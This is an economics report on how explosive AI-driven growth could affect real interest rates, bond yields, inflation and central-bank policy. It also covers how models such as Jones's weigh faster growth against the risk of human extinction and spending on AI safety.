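Under the standard theory, explosive growth would raise real interest rates far above any official estimate of the neutral rate. Several economists dispute that result, and bond yields have tended to fall on good news about AI.

### Growth, impatience and saving

People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save this year. Many would rather borrow and spend some of their future income now. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

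To put this in symbols, let c be a person's spending this year and *g* the rate at which it will grow. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar of spending is worth c^(−γ), so it matters less to someone who already spends a lot. A higher γ means a stronger wish to smooth spending over time. People are also impatient and discount next year's enjoyment at a rate ρ. A dollar saved today becomes 1 + r dollars next year, and people are content with their saving when spending the dollar now and saving it are worth the same to them:

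c^(−γ) = [(1 + r) / (1 + ρ)] × [c(1 + *g*)]^(−γ)

Cancelling c gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^γ, which is approximately

r = ρ + γ*g*

The real interest rate equals people's impatience (ρ) plus the growth rate times the strength of their wish to smooth consumption (γ). The table uses ordinary values of ρ = 1 percent and γ = 1.5.

| Annual growth | Real interest rate | Nominal rate with 2% inflation | Value today of $1,000 due in ten years, adjusted for inflation |
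|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 6% | $676 |
| 10% | 16% | 18% | $227 |
| 30% | 46% | 48% | $23 |

The approximation slightly understates the real rate at the bottom of the table, where the exact figure is about 50 percent. The last column shows the risk to holders of long-term bonds. An investor who paid $676 for the promise of $1,000 would lose 97 percent of it if everyone suddenly expected growth of 30 percent instead of 2 percent.

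The implied real interest rate also becomes less certain as growth rises. If γ is between 1 and 2, the real rate is between 3 and 5 percent at 2 percent growth, and between 31 and 61 percent at 30 percent growth.

The formula gives too high a rate even for today's economy. Paulson estimates the real neutral rate at about 1.1 percent, and Rachel (2026), in *What next for r*?*, puts it at about 0.6 percent for the advanced economies as a group. Rachel's model includes forces that the formula omits, such as saving for retirement and investors' demand for safe assets. In one of its two AI scenarios, productivity growth is 0.75 percentage points higher for a decade and 0.25 points higher after that. In the more pessimistic one, growth rises by only 0.25 points, while firms gain more power to raise prices and more of national income goes to capital. On Rachel's charts, both scenarios raise the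 real neutral rate by less than one percentage point.

### The return on machines that build machines

In the economy where AI and robots can do every job, the neutral rate comes directly from the machines. Korinek gives it as

r* = A − δ

where A is again the number of machines that one machine can build in a year and δ is depreciation. Anyone with savings can buy a machine and let it multiply, so nobody would lend for less than that return. With A = 1 and depreciation of 5 percent, the real neutral rate is 95 percent. With A at one-third, roughly the ratio of output to capital today, it is about 28 percent.

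This equation and the saving formula can both hold because people choose how much to invest. The machines' productivity determines the interest rate, and growth then adjusts until people are content with their saving. Growth of 30 percent requires a real interest rate of 46 percent, so each machine has to build about half a machine a year. It also requires people to invest about 69 percent of output, compared with roughly a fifth in the United States now. Saving that much would be extraordinary for households living on wages, but less so if most income went to machine owners who reinvested it.

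### Paulson's "truly transformative" case

In Paulson's March 2026 speech, the nominal neutral rate is 3.5 percent in the "truly transformative" case, only 0.4 percentage points above the medium case. The gap is the same in real terms.

Under the saving formula with γ = 1.5, a rise of 0.4 points in the real rate requires only slightly more than a quarter of a point of extra growth. Paulson's low and medium cases suggest a looser link, since productivity growth rises by about one point between them and the rate by only 0.6. On that basis, the high case would have about two-thirds of a point of extra growth. These two estimates put long-run productivity growth between 2.5 and 2.9 percent a year. American productivity growth had already averaged 2.6 percent over the previous couple of years, so Paulson's transformative scenario looks much like that recent growth continuing permanently.

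The case is so mild because Paulson took the rates from FOMC participants' projections rather than calculating them from growth. The lowest, 2.5 percent, is the participants' median projection from before the pandemic, and the middle one, 3.1 percent, is their median in March 2026. The highest is the top of the narrower range in the Summary of Economic Projections. Participants project the values they consider most likely, so a rate from that range cannot describe an economy that none of them expects. In the speech, "transformative" means a lasting improvement on the historical average, which would matter a great deal for living standards but would bear little resemblance to an industrial revolution.

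Paulson noticed that professional forecasters disagree widely about productivity growth over the next ten years but hardly at all about the long-run federal funds rate. If growth drives interest rates, forecasters who disagree about growth should also disagree about rates. Paulson acknowledged that there may be institutional reasons why the rate forecasts are so similar. For example, a forecaster who stays close to the Fed's own median is unlikely to look foolish.

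### Who would hold the safe bonds

The saving formula treats the whole country as one person whose income rises with the economy, and automation could make that a poor description. In Korinek's slides, investment in AI pushes the neutral rate up, while disruption in the labour market pushes it down because workers who fear for their jobs save more. The size of the second effect depends on household finances.

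Under common assumptions, uncertainty about future spending changes the formula to

r = ρ + γ*g* − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of spending growth, a measure of how widely it might vary. At 10 percent growth, σ would have to be about 25 percent to bring the real rate down from 16 percent to 4. National consumption is much steadier than that. A single worker whose profession might disappear could easily face that much risk, though, so the result depends on how far people can insure each other.

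Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model with different kinds of households in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. The risk-free rate can fall because the people who buy safe bonds do not gain from AI. If their spending were going to shrink by 1 percent a year, the simple formula would give a real rate of −0.5 percent, however fast the economy grew.

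For the safe rate to stay near zero, something must also stop the winners from borrowing at that rate to buy more machines, since their borrowing would push it back up. Lenders might refuse them, or the winners might think the investment too risky at any scale. If neither obstacle is large, rates should rise as the standard theory predicts.

The safe rate can be low even when the return on machines is high, because the difference is the reward for risk. Central banks set a safe rate, so Korinek's r* = A − δ, which is the return on machines, would overstate the right policy rate in an economy like Maresca's.

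Income could also move to people who save more of it. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) summarises work by Fornaro and Wolf in which automation transfers income from workers to owners of capital, who spend a smaller share of each extra dollar. Total spending may then fall short of what the economy can produce. A central bank would normally respond by cutting rates, but they may already be at zero.

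The years before AI arrives could look quite different from the years after. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an earlier paper by Maresca, households expect their share of the AI economy to depend on their wealth when AI arrives. They compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent. The two papers reach opposite results largely because they make different assumptions about who gets the gains.

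### Why expected extinction also raises rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that a disaster would affect long-term interest rates in the same direction as a boom. People save in order to spend later, and they have less reason to do so if they may not be alive. If *p* is the yearly chance of extinction, the formula becomes approximately

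r = ρ + *p* + γ*g*

An annual extinction risk of 5 percent would add about five percentage points to the real interest rate. A complete end to scarcity would have a similar effect, because people who could already have whatever they wanted would have no reason to save. If investors took seriously the Dallas Fed's red and purple lines, which represent these two outcomes, long-term rates would rise in either case, and nobody could tell from the rate alone which outcome investors expected.

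In the essay that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They wrote that markets might be right that transformative AI is unlikely within that time, or might be badly underestimating its likelihood.

A third possibility is that growth and interest rates are not so closely linked. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" can take different forms. Someone whose income triples may soon tire of extra meals and clothes. But if AI also brings new kinds of goods, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar may remain almost as valuable as before. People would then keep saving for the future even though they expected to be rich.

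The historical evidence on how real interest rates relate to expected growth is mixed. A later version of the Chow paper compares countries and finds that medium-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship. None of this evidence comes from a frontier economy growing at 10 percent a year, let alone 30.

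### Bond yields around AI releases

If investors think AI could transform the economy, news about AI should move long-term bond yields. A yield is the annual return from holding a bond until it matures. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose government bonds over shares because share prices also depend on companies' future profits, which makes them harder to interpret.

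Bond yields fell around the releases of AI models, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The decline began before the releases, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also corrected for having tested many bonds at once. With a window of fifteen trading days on either side of each date, random dates produced a movement as large as the one around actual releases about 4 percent of the time. With thirty days on either side, they did so about 13 percent of the time, so the evidence from the longer window is weak.

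The pattern is clearer when the releases are grouped by whether the expected date of general AI moved closer or further away around them. Andrews and Farboodi tracked that date on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. It moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, and random dates matched it less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter period. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. Good news about AI therefore seems to have lowered yields, the opposite of what r = ρ + γ*g* predicts if good news means faster growth.

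This evidence has limits. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and the longer periods overlap so much that an average trading day belongs to more than two of them. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the effects, but this fully succeeds only if yields respond to every release in the same way. Removing any single date hardly changes the results, but removing certain sets of two or three dates makes them statistically insignificant.

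In the simplest model, with γ = 2, the fall in yields implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or an end to scarcity by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 1.47 points, which would remove most of the 1.9 percent American trend. Three years of rapid progress in AI are unlikely to have persuaded investors that growth was about to stop. Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falling yields in these terms in the 2025 version of the paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, but they now discuss several alternatives.

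One explanation is Maresca's, in which AI makes the buyers of safe bonds poorer. Ricardo Caballero suggests another, in which gains on AI investments go to wealthy households, which save much of the money and so drive rates down. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 share index or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, which counts against Caballero's explanation because it starts with capital gains. However, the leading AI labs were private companies or parts of larger ones at the time, so these share prices may not have reflected their gains.

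*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, offers a third explanation. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes the government's debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. With an extra 0.5 points, the debt would level off near 124 percent of GDP instead of reaching 172 percent in 2055. They estimate that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully priced in the 0.1-point increase, though their notes give 1.01 for the same case.

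If investors had come to see the debt as safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that cost. The fiscal explanation may still be partly right, since investors worry about inflation and heavy borrowing as well as outright default.

The type of release also seems to matter. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on the earlier results. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This would make sense if investors care about who captures the gains from AI as well as how large they are.

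Share prices are also hard to interpret. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, suggests that investors might buy AI shares as insurance against losing their other income to AI. High prices for those shares could then reflect fear as much as optimism. Chen works at the Federal Reserve Board and had AI agents write all of the paper except the preface.

Investors appear to think AI matters for more than the companies that make it. But the fall in yields could reflect expectations of slower growth, less danger, more inequality or healthier public finances, so a central bank cannot use it to estimate the neutral rate.

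### Spending before the gains arrive

Misjudging the neutral rate would matter far more under explosive growth than it does now. If the nominal neutral rate rose to 18 percent and a central bank kept its policy rate at 4 percent, borrowing would be extremely cheap and inflation would soar. This risk could arise before productivity improved.

The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) uses a model of the American economy to show how optimism about AI can raise inflation. In the model, households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in a year. Households start spending some of the income they expect, and firms invest to prepare for the new technology. The economy cannot yet produce more, so inflation rises and the Fed raises interest rates.

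If the productivity gains arrive on time, the economy's capacity catches up with spending, inflation falls back towards 2 percent and the Fed can cut rates. If the gains never arrive, output and investment drop sharply while inflation stays high, so the Fed has to choose between fighting inflation and supporting output. In a scenario where the Fed ignores the optimism and holds its rate constant, inflation jumps further at the start and stays above target even after productivity improves, because higher productivity has raised the neutral rate.

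Productivity statistics did not yet support the optimism when the article appeared in March 2026. A measure of how efficiently the United States turns labour and capital into output had grown by 1.11 percent a year since the launch of ChatGPT, slightly below its historical average of 1.23 percent. The model treats the arrival of productivity gains as fixed, but higher interest rates could discourage firms from investing in AI and delay the gains that would bring inflation down.

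Fed officials have disagreed about how AI will affect inflation and interest rates. In *AI-Driven Technology Shock* (2026), Bank of Italy economist Ferrero contrasts Warsh's description of AI as "a significant disinflationary force" with Barr's view that the AI boom is "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". In Ferrero's simulations of the euro area, either could be right, depending on timing.

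| Change in productivity | Real neutral rate | Inflation | What the central bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden permanent gain of 1 percent | Falls at first | Falls | Cut rates |
| Permanent gain spread over five years | Rises for a while | Rises if the bank ignores the higher neutral rate | Lean towards higher rates |
| Growth rises gradually from 1 to 1.3 percent a year | Ends up higher but may fall first | Falls if the bank moves to the new rate too soon | Wait for evidence |

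In the third case, a central bank that immediately raised rates to their new long-run level could cause a recession. In the second case, reacting strongly to actual inflation worked about as well as tracking a neutral rate, which nobody can observe. These results come from preliminary notes, and Ferrero recommends them only for qualitative lessons.

The changes in these simulations are also tiny compared with explosive growth. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would match Ferrero's 1 percent gain every two weeks. Waiting for evidence is sensible when the neutral rate moves by a few tenths of a percentage point over several years, but a central bank that waited a year in an explosive economy might find its interest rate wrong by tens of percentage points.

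### Cheap goods and scarce people

Once machines could make most things, those things would keep getting cheaper compared with anything that needed a person. Korinek expects "human touch" to become the bottleneck. People might still want a human nurse or teacher, or a live musician, and the number of humans would not grow with the number of machines.

A central bank could meet a 2 percent inflation target while some prices fell and others rose rapidly. Suppose people spend 70 percent of their money on machine-made goods and 30 percent on human services, and that machine-made goods get 10 percent cheaper each year. For average inflation to be 2 percent, the price of human services has to rise by 30 percent a year. At that rate, the cost of a nursing home would double about every two and a half years.

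The bank could instead let average prices fall. If the price of human services rose by only 3 percent a year, overall prices would drop by about 6 percent. Steady deflation makes debts harder to repay unless incomes rise fast enough, and workers in declining occupations might have to accept pay cuts. Economists normally regard deflation as a sign of weak demand, but it would not be one here.

These diverging prices also make the "real" interest rate ambiguous. A saver who earned the 48 percent nominal rate from the first table could buy about 64 percent more machine-made goods after a year, but only about 14 percent more hours of nursing. Someone saving for care in old age would therefore face a much lower real rate than someone saving for a house built by robots.

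### Unemployment in one part of the economy

AI will probably not affect every industry at once, and a central bank has only one policy rate for all of them. Brault and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Canada, built a model of this problem. In the model, AI arrives in a sector with 30 percent of the economy's spending and workers, while the other 70 percent is unchanged. Workers cannot move between the sectors in the short run, and employers cannot cut wages.

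Brault and colleagues compare augmentation, where AI makes each worker more productive at existing tasks, with automation, where machines take over some of those tasks. They set both to raise the sector's output at full employment by the same amount, about 2 percent.

Augmentation and automation both cause unemployment at first. With augmentation, firms need fewer workers for the same output, and they don't cut prices fast enough to sell all the extra goods they could make. Automation is worse because it takes tasks away from workers directly. Firms also all want more machines at once, which raises the cost of renting them, so prices go up and sales fall. This last effect depends on the assumption that the sector cannot get more machines quickly, and Brault and colleagues acknowledge that it could disappear if supply were more flexible.

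The policy rate in the model starts at about 4.2 percent. To restore full employment, the central bank has to cut it by 1.48 percentage points after augmentation and 3.34 points after automation. But lower rates also encourage spending in the other sector, which already has full employment, so the additional spending there only raises wages and prices. In both cases, reducing unemployment by one percentage point raises inflation by about two points. Unemployment is higher after automation, so eliminating it raises inflation more.

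Average inflation can hide differences between industries. If augmentation spreads through much of the economy, falling prices in the AI sector offset rising prices elsewhere, so the central bank may see inflation near zero while many people are out of work in one industry and wages are climbing in another.

In this model, a 2 percent gain in a sector with 30 percent of spending adds only about 0.6 percent to total output. If the necessary rate cut grows in proportion to automation, a quarter more automation would take the policy rate almost to zero. A transformed economy might have more room for cuts if its neutral rate were 16 or 46 percent, but it would have almost none in Maresca's version, where the safe rate is already near zero.

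Interest rate cuts could also do harm if the old jobs are not coming back. Brault and colleagues warn that supporting employment at existing wages may delay the move to new kinds of work. In *AI Paradox* (2026), they describe the main challenge as distinguishing such structural change from an ordinary slump as it happens.

Korinek, drawing on unfinished notes with Mikael Juselius of the Bank of Finland, calls monetary policy a "blunt instrument" for unemployment caused by automation. A lower interest rate helps people who can borrow, including many whose jobs are safe. It does little for a former accountant with no income, because banks are unlikely to lend to them at any interest rate. Korinek considers fiscal policy, meaning taxes and government spending, the best tool for addressing this unemployment. The government can send money to the people who need it, and the central bank can concentrate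 on the economy as a whole.

The kind of fiscal policy matters, though. Giving displaced workers money would protect their living standards but might not restore their jobs. In the Bank of Canada model, people split their spending between the two sectors in fixed proportions, so most of any payment would go to the sector that was already short of workers. Creating jobs in the AI sector would take a more specific measure, such as a wage subsidy or government purchases. In the displacement scenario that Warsh described, where workers cannot move quickly enough, help with retraining might do more. If machines eventually did most work better than people, none of these policies would bring back the old level of employment, and the issue would become how to share income. Korinek's proposals for that case include a universal basic income and giving everyone a stake in capital.

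Governments' ability to pay for all this depends on which side of the interest rate dispute is right. With ρ = 1 percent and γ = 1.5, the real interest rate is 16 percentage points above the growth rate when the economy grows by 30 percent a year. A government that owed a year's output and had to refinance all of it at that rate would need taxes to exceed its non-interest spending by about 12 percent of output to stop the debt from growing faster than the economy. In Maresca's economy, with growth of 11 percent and a safe rate near zero, the same debt would shrink relative to output by about a tenth each year with no such surplus.

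## Catastrophe and extinction in an economic scenario

Extinction is the only outcome on the Dallas Fed's chart for which GDP per person is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero output by zero people. The purple line's fall to zero is therefore symbolic, not calculated.

### Where the line should go

Output per person can rise in a catastrophe that falls well short of extinction. In a standard growth model where machines earn a third of all income, a disaster that killed half the population but spared the machines would raise output per survivor by about 26 percent, because each survivor would have more equipment. A real society that lost half its people would probably fall into chaos and produce less, but the model's arithmetic alone does not move output per person towards zero.

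O'Neill and colleagues draw a similar line for the whole world. It shows rapid AI-driven growth until 2030 and drops to zero in 2031. They base it partly on the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that growth will look normal until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", in which case economic statistics would not help predict the catastrophe.

Treating extinction as zero consumption also causes problems in calculations, because in the usual formulas a person's wellbeing falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then outweigh everything else. Chen notes in the preface to *Hedging the Singularity* that it is cleaner to treat consumption after extinction as "undefined, not zero".

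GDP is a poor measure of the loss from extinction. If GDP per person is counted as zero after extinction, a 1 percent chance of extinction lowers its expected value by 1 percent, or about six months of normal growth. Hardly anyone would consider a 1 percent chance that everyone dies equivalent to a six-month delay in growth. Extinction also eliminates production in every later year, which one year's GDP leaves out, and people value being alive far more than the things they buy.

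### Growth against survival

Economists estimate the value of life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. US government agencies use about $10 million per life. For a 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what an average American consumes.

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this ratio to ask how much risk of extinction faster growth is worth. He imagines a planner who decides for everyone. AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. The planner chooses when to stop, and any survivors keep what they have gained. Another year is worthwhile as long as

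δ × v < g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, and g is the growth rate. At first the cost is 1 percent × 6 = 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. The planner stops when v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and v rises slowly. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accepts a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2 percent risk.

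Doubling the yearly risk to 2 percent changes the answer. The first year then costs 12 percent of consumption, more than the gain, so the planner never starts for any of the three values of γ. Jones says the 1 and 2 percent figures are "completely made up". Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart, so the model cannot determine whether to go ahead.

### What infinite consumption is worth

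In a second version, the planner faces a one-time risk of extinction when AI arrives, followed by permanently faster growth if humanity survives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows the largest risk the planner would accept. In two of the columns, AI also cuts the ordinary death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
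|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction when γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, the wellbeing of a person who consumes *c* times today's average is 7 − 1/*c*. That equals 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite consumption would raise wellbeing by only one-sixth. If the alternative were today's living standards forever, a planner would accept a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver half of the improvement anyway, once later years are discounted, so the acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

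If γ is 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher values of γ.

Longer lives change the result because they do not lose value as people get richer. In the model, the planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year plus the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent and makes the future a third more valuable, which is just enough to offset a one-in-four chance of losing it.

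Caring more about future generations can therefore make the planner willing to accept either less risk or more. With less discounting and γ = 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI lengthens them. The 91 percent figure is partly due to the assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

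### What the model leaves out

Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk, in which case it could be better to wait. The planner also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, because it could leave nobody to rebuild.

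Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises a problem with γ in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* Studies find that when income rises by 10 percent, people value their lives 5 to 10 percent more. In Jones's formula, that implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8, low enough for the planner to gamble almost everything on infinite consumption. With γ = 2, the value of life would have to rise by about 22 percent. But this evidence comes from ordinary differences in income and may not apply to people 55 times as rich as today's Americans.

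The model also assumes that everyone shares the gains. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects that consumption and survival leave out much of what makes life good, such as health, relationships and control over one's own decisions. In practice, no planner controls AI development either. In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones describes AI companies as caught in a "classic prisoner's dilemma" (Gilson, 2026). Each company expects its rivals to continue if it slows down, and thinks it may be safer than they are, so they all keep racing.

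### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI development will continue and asks what society should pay to make it safer. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

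In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

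These amounts look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per person. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The likely cause is a mismatch of units, since Jones measures spending against ten years of output but the value of life against one year of consumption. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

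Less extreme changes in the assumptions restore the case for spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety. Lashkari quotes critics who think the survey's wording encouraged worry. But the baseline is also pessimistic about what spending can achieve, and each of the first few billion dollars might achieve far more than the average dollar in a programme costing a year's GDP.

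Other research supports spending more without depending on Jones's figures. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They do not rely on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, because it could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner might give up a substantial share of consumption even when the long-run risk of extinction seems almost negligible.

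### Extinction, disruption and a bust

Discussions of AI catastrophe often conflate extinction, severe disruption that most people survive, and a collapse in investment. Central banks have tools and duties for dealing with the last two, but none for extinction.

In an investment bust, such as Warsh's disappointment scenario, share prices fall, companies cancel data centres, and lenders lose money. Central banks can cut interest rates and lend to banks that are short of cash. The Fed cut its policy rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent in 2001 as the dotcom boom collapsed. Supervisors can prepare by making banks hold more capital and testing whether they could withstand a crash.

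Severe disruption might come from an AI-assisted attack on payment systems or power grids, a danger Warsh has also mentioned. The Fed has to protect the payment systems it runs. It cannot repair a power grid, but it can stop a breakdown from turning into a banking crisis. The day after the September 11 attacks in 2001, it lent banks about $46 billion through its standing facility for short-term loans. On its website, the Fed describes its role as providing "a safe, flexible, and stable monetary and financial system", which covers both this work and responding to a bust.

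An AI-designed virus that most people survived would also be a severe disruption. Central banks could keep credit flowing, as they did during Covid-19, while health services dealt with the virus. GDP would still be a useful, though incomplete, measure of such a disaster because people and an economy would remain.

A central bank could raise interest rates to slow investment in AI and reduce the risk of extinction, but higher rates would also slow housebuilding and the rest of the economy, and its legal goals do not include preventing extinction. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, both of which are matters for governments.

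### Whether a central bank should mention extinction

There is a good argument that a central bank should say nothing about extinction, because the risk cancels out of its interest-rate decisions. Let *p* be the chance of extinction, X the loss it would cause, and L(i) the loss from inflation and unemployment at interest rate *i* if people survive. The expected loss is

(1 − *p*) L(i) + *p*X

X is enormous but the same at every interest rate, so the best rate is the one that minimizes L(i), whatever *p* is. A central bank that published an estimate of *p* would risk its credibility on a subject outside its expertise without improving its decisions.

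This argument works only if the risk does not affect the economy while people are still alive. But fear of extinction would raise long-term interest rates, so the central bank would need to know what investors believed about the risk, even if it did not need to know whether they were right.

Leaving extinction out also distorts averages. Jones points out that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to be dangerous, so ignoring extinction overstates outcomes most on the explosive paths. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth raised average GDP per person in 2050 to about $520,000. If half of those explosive cases end in extinction, the average drops to about $330,000. The result is about the same whether the extinction cases are counted as zero or excluded and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

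A central bank can avoid most of this problem by stating that its growth scenarios assume human survival and by leaving estimates of extinction risk to others. Its researchers can still study the subject in their own names, as Lashkari and Chen have done. Lashkari urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

Market prices are harder to correct for the risk of extinction. If investors buy AI shares partly as insurance, as Chen suggests, that risk makes the insurance less valuable, because nobody would survive to collect. In Chen's model, AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as other shares per dollar of dividends if the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.8 percent and there is no risk of extinction. The ratio is the same if the yearly chance is 1 percent and one singularity in five ends in extinction. An analyst who assumed that humanity would survive would therefore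 underestimate how likely investors thought a singularity was.

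## How growth assumptions enter a forecast, and where an explosive path fails

Even a central bank that assumes humanity will survive cannot easily include explosive growth in its forecast. Its staff estimate trend growth from past data, put the estimate into a model, run the model two or three years ahead and publish the most likely result. Each of these steps can exclude an explosive path, although staff can override any of them.

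### Estimating the trend

Growth varies so much from year to year that the trend is hard to see. Economists estimate the trend with a filter, a rule for splitting each surprise in the data into a temporary part and a change in the trend.

Holston, Laubach and Williams (2023), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19*, describe one of the best-known filters. It uses figures for output, inflation and short-term interest rates. If output grows faster than the model predicted while inflation stays stable, the economy's capacity has probably grown too, so the filter's estimates of potential output and trend growth go up. Two of its equations matter most here:

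trend growth this quarter = trend growth last quarter + shock

real neutral rate = c × trend growth + other influences

The shocks are as likely to be negative as positive, so the model's forecast of trend growth for every future year is the latest estimate. The filter therefore never projects an acceleration, though it can follow one that has already begun. Holston and colleagues estimate that c is close to 1, so a one-point error in trend growth causes an error of about one point in the neutral rate. These estimates come out every quarter but are not official forecasts, according to the New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*.

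Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, use a simpler filter that shows how slowly such estimates move:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain, λ, is the share of each surprise that a forecaster treats as a change in the trend. With annual data, a gain of about 0.10 best matches how professional forecasters revised their views of productivity between 1996 and 2004.

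Suppose the true trend jumps from 2 to 5 percent, and growth then comes in at exactly 5 percent every year. With a gain of 0.1, the filter closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year:

estimate after *t* years = 5 − 3 × 0.9^*t*

The estimate is 2.3 percent after one year, about 2.8 percent after three and still just under 4 percent after ten. If growth keeps accelerating, the estimate falls further behind. The table applies the same gain to the growth models' fast case, which reaches a finite-time singularity in year 20.

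| Year | Actual growth | Filter's estimate of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 20% | 10.3% |
| 18 | 50% | 17.5% |

A low gain makes sense when most surprises are temporary. Under the formula that Edge and colleagues use, a gain of 0.1 is best if the variance of temporary movements in growth is 90 times the variance of yearly changes in the trend. If temporary movements are typically about 1.5 percentage points, a typical yearly change in the trend is only 0.16 points. A three-point jump in the trend would be 19 times that size. The filter assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution, under which a jump that large would practically never happen.

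Economists now date the acceleration in American productivity to the mid-1990s, but forecasters took years to recognize it. Edge and colleagues record that the average professional forecast of long-run productivity growth fell from 1.6 percent in early 1995 to 1.4 percent in 1997. It was still only 1.7 percent in 1999, then jumped to 2.4 percent in 2000. Poor data contributed to the delay. The official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7 percent in January 1997 and 2.5 percent two years later.

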